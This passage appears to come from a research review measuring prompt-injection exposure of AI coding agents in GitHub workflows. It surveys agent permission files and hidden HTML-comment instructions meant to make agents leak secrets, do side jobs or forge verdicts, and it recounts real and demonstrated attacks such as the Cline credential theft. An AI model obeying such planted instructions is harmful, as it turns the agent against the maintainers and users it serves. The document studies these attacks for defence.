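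Measurement may even become less accurate as maintainers improve their workflows. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue number in the prompt, rather than the issue's title and body, and to let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the maintainers' instructions from the outsider's text and may make an injection less likely to succeed, but the agent still reads that text. If a maintainer made only this change, TaintAWI would no longer count the workflow, although an outsider could still start the agent, send it text and try to use whatever access it has.

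Some of the uncounted workflows would not meet the definition of exposure. An outsider cannot start the morning summary, and the default check prevents them from triggering Claude by mentioning its name. The clearest omissions are workflows that outsiders can trigger and in which the agent fetches their issues itself. To count these, a researcher would have to read the agent's instructions and tool list as well as trace the flow of data through the file.

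## Surveys of the permissions written into agent configuration files

A workflow file may not list everything an agent is allowed to do. Many projects also keep configuration files for coding agents, often for developers who run an agent on their own machines. These files hold several kinds of setting:

| Kind | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | Tells the agent in plain language how to work on the project |
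| Skill | Gives the agent instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task |
| Hook | Runs a command automatically at a set point in the agent's work |
| Tool-server declaration | Names a program that offers the agent more tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Advance approval | Lists commands that the agent may run without asking anyone |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to look into an outsider's issue, and a prompt injection in the issue leads the agent to try a command. Normally the agent's software asks the developer first, but if the project has approved that command in advance, it runs at once. Advance approvals therefore affect how much damage an injection could do. However, configuration files don't show whether the agent ever reads an outsider's text, and in this example a developer started the agent, so counting risky files doesn't measure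 how many workflows are exposed.

Anthropic documents three kinds of permission rule for Claude Code, its coding agent. An allow rule lets a command run without approval, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. The software, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so text in a prompt or an instruction file does not change what they permit.

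Public repositories contain only some of the permission rules that developers set. When a developer approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a local settings file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that file is not committed to the repository, so surveys include only the rules that a team shares. A configuration file can also remain in a repository after developers stop using the agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that such a file shows only that somebody set up an agent at least once.

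### Broad approvals and unpinned packages

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration files of 3,171 public repositories. They found candidates through GitHub topics, project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent files. Of 9,295 candidates, they dropped 3,065 with no agent configuration, 1,633 with only instruction files, and 1,322 with a single kind of component and fewer than five skills. After removing duplicates and failed scans, they were left with 2,660 "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of skills.

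They looked for three security problems. The first is an unpinned tool-server package, one with no fixed version. The second is a broad execution grant in a settings file, such as approval for every shell command or every Python program. The third is a similarly broad approval inside a skill.

| Problem | Setups | Share of all setups | Setups with the relevant component | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
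| Unpinned tool-server package | 260 | 9.8% | 1,063 | 24.5% |
| Broad approval in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 1,988 | 5.1% |
| Broad execution grant in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 533 | 12.6% |
| Any of the three | 409 | 15.4% | | |

The same 260 setups produce a rate of 9.8% or 24.5%:

260 ÷ 2,660 ≈ 9.8%

260 ÷ 1,063 ≈ 24.5%

The lower rate is the share of all setups that have an unpinned package. The higher rate is the share among setups that declare a tool server, which is more useful for judging how carefully maintainers handle such packages. Some declarations may point to a remote server and have no local package to pin, so the rate among setups that could pin something may be even higher. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset with 9,200 tool-server declarations, lists the frequency of pinning as a question for future research.

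Broad approvals are more common in skills than in settings when the denominator is all setups, but more than twice as common in settings as in skills when it is only the setups with the relevant component. Even 12.6% may be too low, because some of the 533 setups have hooks or other settings but no list of approved commands.

The researchers left out 1,633 repositories that had only instruction files. These have no tool servers, skills or settings, so they can't have any of the three problems. In the final sample of 3,171 repositories, 409 setups and 19 collections (13.5%) had at least one of the problems. Including the instruction-only repositories would lower that to 8.9%.

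For prompt injection, the relevant figure is 6.2% rather than 15.4%. Those 165 setups had a broad approval in settings or a skill, which an injected instruction could use. The other 244 had only an unpinned package, and pinning a package, like pinning an action, does not stop an injection.

Even a broad approval does not prove a flaw, because the maintainers may need it, a sandbox may confine the agent, or a deny rule elsewhere may override it. Kapner and colleagues did not run the agents or look for problems that their scanner had missed, so they could not measure recall. Tool servers are especially easy to miss when the file that lists them has an unusual name. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found the most common name, `mcp.json`, in only 30.7% of the applications that keep their list in a file. Not all of those applications are coding agents, and coding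 agents' file names may be more consistent.

### An error that two programs shared

Kapner and colleagues checked their scanner with a second program, which downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same rules. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could decide, or 98.7%. The researchers included a category in the main results only if the two programs agreed on at least 97% of its findings.

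Both programs misread one permission rule. The `find` command searches for files, but some of its options run other programs or delete files, so the scanner treated a general approval for `find` as permission to run anything. According to Anthropic, Claude Code still prompts the developer before using those options, even with a general approval. The same team had written both programs from the same definitions, so the second program repeated the mistake and confirmed the false findings.

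The researchers discovered the error during a review and removed 62 findings, 36 from settings files and 26 from skills. The scanner had originally reported 161 broad grants in settings, so 22% of them were wrong even though the second program had confirmed them. The number of setups in that category, one of the two that matter most for prompt injection, fell from 83 to 67. The overall rate hardly changed because unpinned packages make up most of it, so looking at that rate alone would not have revealed the error.

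Giving Claude Code the rule and checking whether it asked for approval could have caught the mistake. Kapner and colleagues recommend running such tests on each version of an agent, since a setting's effect can change even when the file doesn't. For example, a project's settings could once turn on a mode that skips approval prompts, but Claude Code has ignored that setting in project files since version 2.1.257.

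### What the human review adds

One of the researchers also judged the findings by hand, grouped into pairs of one repository and one rule. The comparison used Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Across 743 pairs, the reviewer agreed with the automated labels 93.3% of the time (κ = 0.76, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But 157 of these pairs were disputed, usually because it was unclear from the file alone whether something was a problem or, for instance, a template or test example. A language model had decided these cases, and the reviewer agreed with it on only 70.7% of them, compared with about 62% expected by chance (κ = 0.23).

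These percentages imply about 50 disagreements in total, 46 of them over disputed pairs. The κ of 0.76 therefore mostly reflects easy cases and is weak evidence of the model's judgement on hard ones.

But the disputed pairs have little effect on the main results. Besides the three security problems, Kapner and colleagues counted three kinds of missing or badly formatted component, and 17.9% of setups had at least one of the six. Rejecting every disputed pair would lower that figure to 17.8%, and accepting them all would raise it to 18.3%. The choice of checks mattered far more. The scanner's full list of 31 checks flagged 25.5% of setups, while the six alone flagged 18.9% before any correction.

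The reviewer probably missed the `find` error too. The correction later removed 17 pairs on which the two programs had agreed, but outside the disputed pairs, the reviewer disagreed with the automated labels only about four times in 586. The reviewer must therefore have accepted most of the 17, unless many of them were disputed for some other reason.

### Rules that only the model can follow

Kapner and colleagues did not count instruction files separately, but these files are common in well-known projects. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the main folder of 26.3%. Many developers use these files to state security rules.

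Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce. The study searched 481 `CLAUDE.md` files and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model identified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control matching each one. For example, a deny rule can block a named command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets", because permission rules match commands and file paths, not file contents.

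The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 extracts against a stricter standard, which lowered the estimate to 4.4%. The model had often made a mistake like the one about `find`, treating a permission rule that could name the command as if it covered every condition in the sentence. Yan also rechecked the study's list of controls after the labelling and found three errors or omissions, none of which changed a label.

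The extraction caught only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Most of the repositories had no stars, so the rates may not apply to large projects. The rates also count any control that exists, whether or not the project has turned it on. But even by the higher estimate, more than four fifths of the rules depend on the model's interpretation unless the team adds its own check. The warnings against prompt injection that Khelifi and colleagues counted in agentic workflows also depend on the model's interpretation.

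Few agent configuration files seem to declare permissions. Madatha (2026) reports in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* that fewer than 1% of 6,145 such files do, compared with 33% of workflows. This is weak evidence because it rests on 31 correctly identified cases and the sample includes instruction files, where Claude Code does not keep its permission rules.

### Risky skills and malicious skills

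Surveys of skills report much higher rates, partly because they count more kinds of problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces and found at least one risky pattern in 26.1% of them. Almost half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, such as unpinned packages or excessive permissions. On 200 skills that researchers had labelled by hand, the scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%.

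Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and compared several scanners that look for malicious ones. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). The rate also depended on whether skills or repositories were counted. In one marketplace, 19.3% of skills had a warning from at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained such a skill.

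The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the rest of its repository. Only 15, or 0.52% of the flagged cases, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers examined 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless, but the sample is so small that up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

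A skill written in good faith can still include a broad approval. In Claude Code, an approval written into a skill takes effect when the skill starts and lasts until the user's next message. If the agent reads an outsider's issue during that time, an injected instruction could use the approval. A scanner that looks for malicious authors is not designed to flag such a skill, so a low rate of malicious skills is not evidence that skills grant few permissions.

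## Counting the hidden instructions that people address to agents

Workflow and configuration files show what an outsider's text could reach, but not whether anyone has tried to exploit that access. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, and more than two million README files (the introductory pages of repositories), for hidden text addressed to AI agents. The issues, pull requests and comments contained 2,281 cases, of which 43 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items.

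People write issues and comments in Markdown, which GitHub turns into a formatted page. An HTML comment stays in the raw text but doesn't appear on that page. Many projects use HTML comments for harmless purposes, such as explaining to contributors how to fill in a bug report. But agents usually receive the raw text, so a maintainer and an agent can read different versions of the same issue. With the issue labeller, the maintainer might see an ordinary crash report, while the agent also sees a hidden paragraph with instructions to do something else.

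### Where the text came from

| Source | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Title and body of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026 | 95,075,061 |
| GH Archive | Issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from late August 2025 to May 2026, and comments only from June to August 2026 | About 47.6 million |
| Popular projects | READMEs of the repositories with the most stars in June 2026 | 2,000,000 |
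| New projects | READMEs of repositories created from October 16 to 22, 2026 | 250,000 |

The crawl is the best of these sources because it is complete for its four months. GH Archive, the public event record that Koishybayev, Muralee and their colleagues used to find repositories, now misses most GitHub activity. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issue volume that the crawl recorded, and it has lacked the text of pull requests since October 9, 2025. Repeating the older surveys' sampling today would therefore produce a much shorter initial list of projects.

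Where the crawl and the archive overlap, Nakibly and Babo found similar rates of AI-directed hidden text in issues, so they treat the archive's rates as usable and its totals as minimums. The attack rates are also similar, at one in 3.0 million items in the crawl (32 attacks) and one in 4.3 million in the archive (11 attacks).

The gaps affect where the attacks seem to be. Only four of the 43 were in pull requests, all from the months of the crawl, but for most of the earlier period the archive had no pull request text to search. None of the 43 was in a comment, but the researchers could see comments only through the archive.

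### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

A program first extracted the HTML comments and discarded routine markers left by common GitHub apps. A fast language model, instructed to flag anything doubtful, then screened the rest, and a stronger model re-examined the flagged items. The researchers removed text that came from the projects' own templates and reviewed everything else by hand.

| Stage | Items left |
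|---|---|
| Collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Contain more than template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The manual review removed 2,970 items. Most (1,901) were false alarms or owners' tests of their own agents. Another 1,028 were markers that only conventional software read or for which the researchers found no reader. The rest were 30 attacks on ordinary workflow scripts and 11 harmless, openly declared security tests.

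This review gives good evidence of precision but little evidence of recall. The researchers did not check a sample of the 4.87 million items with hidden text that the first model passed over. If one in 100,000 of those contained an attack, the models missed about 49 attacks, more than the study found. To rule out a rate that low, someone would have to read about 300,000 random items and find no attacks.

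The choice of screening model adds to the doubt. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which followed some of the attacks when they later tested it as an agent. When screening, they told Luna to treat the hidden text as data and marked where that text began and ended, but text that could mislead it as an agent might still have misled it as a screener.

### Why simpler counts go wrong

The obvious way to look for prompt injection is to search for typical phrases. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 such phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. In 53 of these, the phrase appeared by coincidence. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to detect or clean such text.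 The remaining false positives were mostly notices about AI use, checklists and games.

The seven remaining matches may include visible attacks, because the phrase search covered both visible and hidden text. The main study counted only hidden text, and for the same month it found at most four attacks by people other than the repository's owner. The researchers do not describe the seven matches, and some may have been hidden or harmless. But if half of them were visible attacks, the main study would have missed about as many attacks that month as it found. An attacker has little reason to hide an instruction from a maintainer if the agent acts within seconds of the issue being opened.

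Templates cause a different error. Many projects have a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in hidden notes, and GitHub copies the template into each new post. If the template asks AI agents to identify themselves, a search will find that instruction in every pull request and wrongly count it as the contributor's.

To find such copies, Nakibly and Babo collected every version of the relevant projects' templates since August 2025. They treated a hidden passage as template text if it matched a note in a template exactly, apart from case, punctuation and spacing. They also accepted a match if one text contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long, or if the two had nearly the same vocabulary:

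distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text ≥ 0.85

Of the 13,141 items that the second model kept, 7,890 (60%) were entirely template text. The researchers did not simply discard repeated passages, because an attacker can also post the same text many times.

Although removing templates makes sense in a study of who writes to agents, it would be a mistake in a study of how often agents encounter hidden instructions, because a contributor's agent may read the template each time it opens a pull request. A count of those encounters could be several times higher than 2,281.

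Relying on the models' labels would have distorted the results even more, giving a rate of one attack in 140,000 items instead of one in 3.3 million. Among the 5,251 items left after the template check, the second model had labelled 1,019 as attacks. The researchers confirmed only 32 of these (3%) and rejected 830. Another 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, whose commanding tone resembled that of an attack. The other 11 confirmed attacks came from items that the model had classified only as attempts to steer an agent's writing.

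A second reviewer independently labelled 243 of the items, including all 43 attacks, and the reviewers settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish how often they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much the final categories depend on who assigned them.

### Why the victim defines an attack

The same sentence can be an attack or a normal setting. It is configuration when a maintainer tells the project's labeller to skip an issue, but an attack when an outsider tells the same agent to skip a security check. Nakibly and Babo therefore look at who would be harmed, and call hidden text an attack if its purpose is to turn somebody else's agent against that person or project, whoever wrote it.

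| Category | Purpose of the hidden text | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | Coordinates or instructs a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) |
| Content override | Steers what an agent writes, such as the language of its code reviews | 374 (16%) |
| Defensive text | Restricts other people's agents, or asks them to identify themselves | 345 (15%) |
| Attack | Turns an agent against the people it works for | 43 (2%) |

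Under this definition, a repository's owner can also be an attacker. The researchers found attacks in four popular READMEs, but there were only two different attack texts, each of which appeared in a repository and in a renamed copy of it. One, added by the project's lead developer, tried to make visitors' agents buy a digital token. The other tried to make agents run a long installation and training process without asking their users.

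They found no attacks in the 250,000 READMEs of new repositories and conclude that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Two million popular READMEs contained four attacks, and at that rate 250,000 READMEs would contain 0.5 attacks on average.

Some of the other choices about what to count affect the total. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to demonstrate attacks. Nakibly and Babo count these six because such a service can receive real secrets, and the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief. Without them, the rate would be one in 3.9 million.

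The count of 43 attacks excludes promotional texts, which made up about 6% of the content overrides (roughly 22 findings). One project asked every agent to put the project's advertising header on new files, even in other people's projects, which arguably works against the agent's user. Counting all the promotional texts as attacks would raise the total to about 65.

### Whom the attackers addressed

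Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets that the agent could reach. Another 16 tried to use the agent for a side job. In one of these, a user of a small online game tried to get the owner's coding agent to add a secret reward for that user. The remaining eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example to get an issue past a check.

Eleven of the 16 side jobs came from a single account. On one day it posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, as bait for other people's agents, which were supposed to promote the account before they fixed anything. These posts have a large effect on the percentages:

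| Attacks that | All 43 | Without the bait issues (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Try to steal secrets | 19 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Address a particular agent that the project runs | 24 (56%) | 24 (75%) |
| Target a repository of one of six large technology companies | 19 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Name the agent's real tools or output fields | 9 (21%) | 9 (28%) |

The second column gives a better picture of attacks on other people's projects. Of the 24 attacks that addressed a particular agent, 17 were aimed at agents that triage issues, five at agents that run commands in automated builds and tests, and two at code reviewers. The nine that named real tools or output fields suggest that the attackers had read the workflow first. Apart from the bait account, a few people posted several similar attacks. Counting attacks with the same goal in the same repository on the same day as one, and the bait issues as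 one, reduces the 43 attacks to 28.

Most attackers were outsiders with established accounts. For the 35 attacks where the attacker's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old. Blocking new accounts would therefore have stopped few attacks. Requiring write access would have stopped nearly every attack on another person's project, provided that the agent ran only when the outsider's post triggered it.

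Eight of the 32 attacks addressed no particular agent, so the projects they targeted may not have run one.

### Projects that write to their own agents

The researchers added first-party orchestration to their planned categories after seeing how many projects used hidden comments to coordinate agents. In one project, several agents look for work on the same list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim takes the issue, and the others move on.

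The crawl shows rapid growth in such messages:

| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Orchestration | Content override and defensive text | Attacks | All findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 35 | 83 | 15 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 million | 84 | 113 | 5 | 9.2 |
| August | 24.8 million | 86 | 270 | 8 | 14.7 |
| September | 29.4 million | 297 | 151 | 4 | 15.4 |

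The overall rate more than doubled between June and September, but only because orchestration rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million. The other three categories together were at 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, after a peak in August. Excluding the 11 bait issues, attacks did not increase between June and September, with monthly counts of 4, 5, 8 and 4.

Five projects account for 56% of the orchestration found, so a change in one busy project could shift the total. However, the number of projects in the crawl that coordinated agents this way also rose, from 11 in June to 69 in September. The true volume must be much larger, because almost half of the messages were in comments, which the researchers saw only through the archive.

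The category also includes markers read by a script in the project's agent system rather than by a language model. Nakibly and Babo traced each marker to whatever reads it and found 533 such cases among the 1,519. They excluded markers that only ordinary bots or automated checks read. Without the 533, the total for all categories would fall from 16.0 to 12.2 findings per million items.

Such messages may create a new kind of exposure, because anyone who can comment can type the same marker. A project is safe only if its agent or script checks who wrote it. The researchers found 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, the most useful kinds to forge. They did not examine whether the projects check authorship, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The 47 markers are therefore worth checking for flaws, though nobody has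 yet shown that any of them has one.

Defensive text could be useful for measurement. One project's template asks agents to record which tool and model they are, and an agent did so in a pull request that the researchers examined. Requests like this could reveal agents on contributors' own machines, which a search of workflow files can't find, but not agents that ignore the request.

### How long the attacks stay online

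On November 10, 2026, the researchers checked whether the 43 attacks were still in place. The hidden text was intact in 34, somebody had edited one, and eight were gone. Seven of those eight were bait issues whose author had removed the repositories. Of the 32 attacks that were not bait issues, 30 (94%) were intact, and only one targeted project had deleted the post.

Defensive text survives at about the same rate (95%), so maintainers seem to remove attacks no more often than harmless notes. They may not have noticed text that GitHub doesn't display. Some had closed the issue, but that leaves its text in place.

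The risk from old text depends on how often an agent reads it. A labeller that runs only when an issue opens won't read that issue again, but an agent that searches old issues for duplicates or summarises them every morning might read the same attack many times. The survival rate may also be too high, since the crawl would have missed any attack deleted before the crawl reached it.

### Would the attacks have worked?

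Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models without touching any real project. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack addressed, such as an issue labeller or a code reviewer. It received the post and could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or write a comment. The tools were imitations that only recorded the request. They ran every attack on each model once as written and once with the HTML comments removed, making 430 runs.

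The table shows the results for the attacks as written:

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 (19%) | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict, four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets, and none of the side jobs. One of these eight successes was partial, and seven involved an agent that triages issues, a task for which maintainers have good reason to choose a cheap, fast model. The study does not establish which models the targeted projects used.

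Opus returned no answer for about half of the posts, which stopped the attack but would also have left the issue without a label. In six runs it returned no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

The zeros are less reassuring than they look because each model faced each attack only once. Even if the 43 attacks were a random sample, a model that resisted all of them could still obey up to about 7% of all such attacks. The researchers also judged multi-step attacks by the model's first response alone. The tests could also overstate the risk, because the simulated tools included a shell, which a real labeller may lack, and a real project may have other defences.

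No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed, but the study's design almost guaranteed this result. The study included only attacks hidden in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The researchers also counted an action as compliance only if the same model had not taken it in the run without comments. The test shows that the hidden text caused Luna's actions, but not how well the filter would work against attackers who adapted by putting their instructions in visible text.

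GitHub already removes HTML comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads a post. A filter like this would also delete the other 98% of the findings, including projects' messages to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. That would keep the useful messages, though an outsider's visible text would still reach the agent.

### A campaign aimed at ordinary scripts

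People also hide commands in issues to attack workflows that have no agent. These are attempts at script injection, which work when a workflow pastes the issue's text into a shell command. Nakibly and Babo excluded the 30 cases they found in their manual review. That number doesn't measure how common such attacks are, because they had asked their models to look for text addressed to AI agents, and the models probably discarded most script injection attempts.

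On October 29, 2026, the same two researchers described a single campaign that was larger than that in *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign*, written for their employer, the security company Radware. The attackers used issues, pull requests and comments to inject commands into public projects' workflows and tried to extract data from their build systems. Radware also reported evidence that commands had run. The developer blog rulestack (2026), in *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, credits Radware with finding 83 posts with hidden commands, aimed at 61 repositories.

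The campaign produced 83 posts, almost twice the 43 attacks on agents that the larger study found in about a year. Adding them to that count would nearly triple the apparent number of attacks on agents, although the campaign's posts didn't depend on an agent. A model's ability to recognise an injection doesn't protect against these posts, because the shell runs the command without any model reading it. A project that handles new issues with both a script and an agent has to defend each separately.

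## What case reports and controlled tests add

A survey of workflow files can suggest that an outsider might misuse an agent, and a count of hidden instructions shows that people try. Case reports add an account of how an attack unfolded and what resulted. One well-documented theft is enough to prove that exposure can lead to harm, and the details sometimes reveal a route of attack that researchers' rules for counting exposed workflows leave out.

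Case reports cannot establish what share of exposed workflows is exploitable. Researchers pick targets that look vulnerable and seldom publish failed attempts, so they could report a dozen successes whether nearly every exposed workflow is exploitable or hardly any is. Most of the reports also describe attacks on projects the researchers had set up themselves. These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has suffered one.

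### An attack with victims

The best-documented harm involved Cline, an open-source coding tool with millions of installations. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes an agent that Cline's maintainers added on December 21, 2025 to triage new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, its prompt included the issue's title, and it could run shell commands.

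The job and the workflows that published Cline's nightly releases shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later runs. An outsider could have used the cache to reach the publishing credentials, which also worked for the production versions. A survey might still have rated the possible damage as small, because the maintainers had restricted the job's token and the only secret the agent could reach directly was its model key.

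adnanthekhan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, got no substantive answer to that report or to several later messages, and published on February 9. Cline removed the workflow the same day. It also tried to revoke its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory, records that on February 17 an unauthorized party used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw. It reached roughly 4,000 developers' systems in about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

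The Next Web presents prompt injection as the cause of the theft. adnanthekhan calls the triage workflow the most obvious path but writes that it is unclear how the attacker got in. The harm is certain and the agent probably played a part in it, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. The nightly release workflow failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that suggests somebody had tampered with the cache, and on February 10 an anonymous person claimed by email to hold working credentials.

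The workflow was in place for 50 days. A survey that collected current files after February 9 would have missed it, although the repository's history still records it.

We learn less about agents from the other attacks on real projects. StepSecurity traced the AI-powered campaign of February 2026 to an account called hackerbot-claw, which scanned public repositories for exploitable workflows. According to InfoQ (2026), it ran code in five of the seven repositories it targeted, but mostly through ordinary workflows. The Next Web reports that when the account tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based reviewer, the model refused to follow them. We also can't treat five out of seven as a rate for ordinary workflows, because the account chose its targets after scanning for weaknesses.

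### Demonstrations by researchers

Four sets of demonstrations appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a flaw that the security company Aikido found in workflows using several vendors' models. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, tested agents from three vendors with help from colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Microsoft tested the Claude Code action. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack that the security company Noma demonstrated on GitHub Agentic Workflows.

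| Demonstration | Agent | Access reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Google's issue triage agent | Model key and GitHub token | Fixed within four days |
| Guan, April 2026 | Anthropic's security review action | Model key and GitHub token | Rated critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Guan, April 2026 | Google's Gemini action | Model key | Added warnings to the prompt, paid $1,337 |
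| Guan, April 2026 | GitHub's Copilot agent | Four credentials | Called it a known limitation, paid $500 |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Claude Code action | Model key | Fixed within six days |
| GitLost, July 2026 | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Contents of a private repository | Not documented by GitHub when the press reported it |

Daelman worked on a private copy of Google's project with test credentials, Microsoft in a lab, and Levi in Noma's own test repositories.

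PromptPwnd is the only one of these reports with a headline figure for prevalence, stating that the flaw affects "at least 5 Fortune 500 companies". The post names only Google among the affected companies, and does not describe its method or give the number of companies examined. It reports confirmed exploit paths for only some workflows, and does not state whether all five companies have one. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while it worked with affected companies. That is responsible while flaws remain open, but it means nobody outside Aikido can check the figure. Even if the figure is correct, it shows only that the flaw affects at least 1% of the Fortune 500, and does not measure the share of workflows affected.

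Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* uses a different unit, stars, and reports misconfigured workflows in repositories with more than 200,000 stars combined. That total could represent many projects or very few, since one repository that hackerbot-claw attacked had more than 140,000 stars by itself.

### Commercial interests and outside confirmation

Aikido, Noma, Wiz and Microsoft all sell security products, so alarming findings help their sales. Aikido's post recommends its own scanner as a way to check for the flaw. Fixes and bounties are a useful check on such findings, since a company has no reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's findings. GitHub had at first closed his report, saying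 it could not reproduce the problem, but reopened it after he sent more evidence.

These confirmations are narrower than the headlines suggest. Google's fix confirms that one repository had the flaw Daelman described, but not that five large companies have it. Anthropic rated Guan's finding critical, but the affected action is triggered by pull requests, and GitHub normally withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork. Guan acknowledges this and notes that some projects choose settings that supply the secrets anyway.

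A fix may also leave most of the exposure in place. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new warnings left the agent with the same tools, and that Anthropic had blocked one command without reducing the agent's broad access. He had not tried to defeat Anthropic's fix. Noma holds that no code change can fix the GitLost flaw, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. Both can be right, because a patch may never make a model refuse every such request, but an agent that cannot read private repositories cannot leak them.

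Companies explaining flaws in their own products have the opposite incentive, to understate them. On February 11, Cline told adnanthekhan that it had revoked every publishing token and that users did not need to do anything. The unauthorized release came out six days later, and Cline then corrected its statement.

### Exposure that the counts leave out

Several of these cases involve workflows that a survey might have passed as safe.

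The GitLost agent could read issues, post comments and read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. It could do harm without write access to any code. The ordinary token works only for its own repository, so the maintainers must have supplied another credential. A survey could record the agent as having no secret if a tool outside the agent holds that credential, and as having no write access if a separate job posts the comments. The workflow would then fail the third condition for exposure, even though it would break the Rule of Two and an outsider could use it to publish private files.

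Guan's test of Copilot does not meet the definition of exposure, because a maintainer had to assign the outsider's issue to the agent. That step gave little protection, since the instructions were in a hidden comment and the visible part of the issue looked harmless.

Daelman provides evidence on outside text that agents fetch themselves, which TaintAWI cannot trace. When Aikido tested the Claude Code action with its check on outsiders switched off, leaking a privileged token was "almost always possible", even when Claude collected the text with its own tools. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so "almost always" is not a measured rate, but the result suggests that some of the workflows TaintAWI could not assess have real flaws.

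Daelman also notes that a single setting gives GitHub's `ai-inference` action access to GitHub's tools. Any of Wang and colleagues' 393 `ai-inference` cases with that setting on would also have been running an agent. Researchers should therefore check the setting before classifying the action as a plain language-model call.

Guards can be weaker than they appear in a workflow file. Wiz found that when maintainers let bots start the Claude Code or Codex action, the built-in check could also admit bots from outside the project. A workflow that seemed to trust one particular bot might therefore be open to outsiders. OpenAI tightened its action, and Anthropic clarified its documentation. In GitLost, an automation started the agent by assigning the issue. A guard that checks only which account started the run might then check the automation's account instead of the outsider's.

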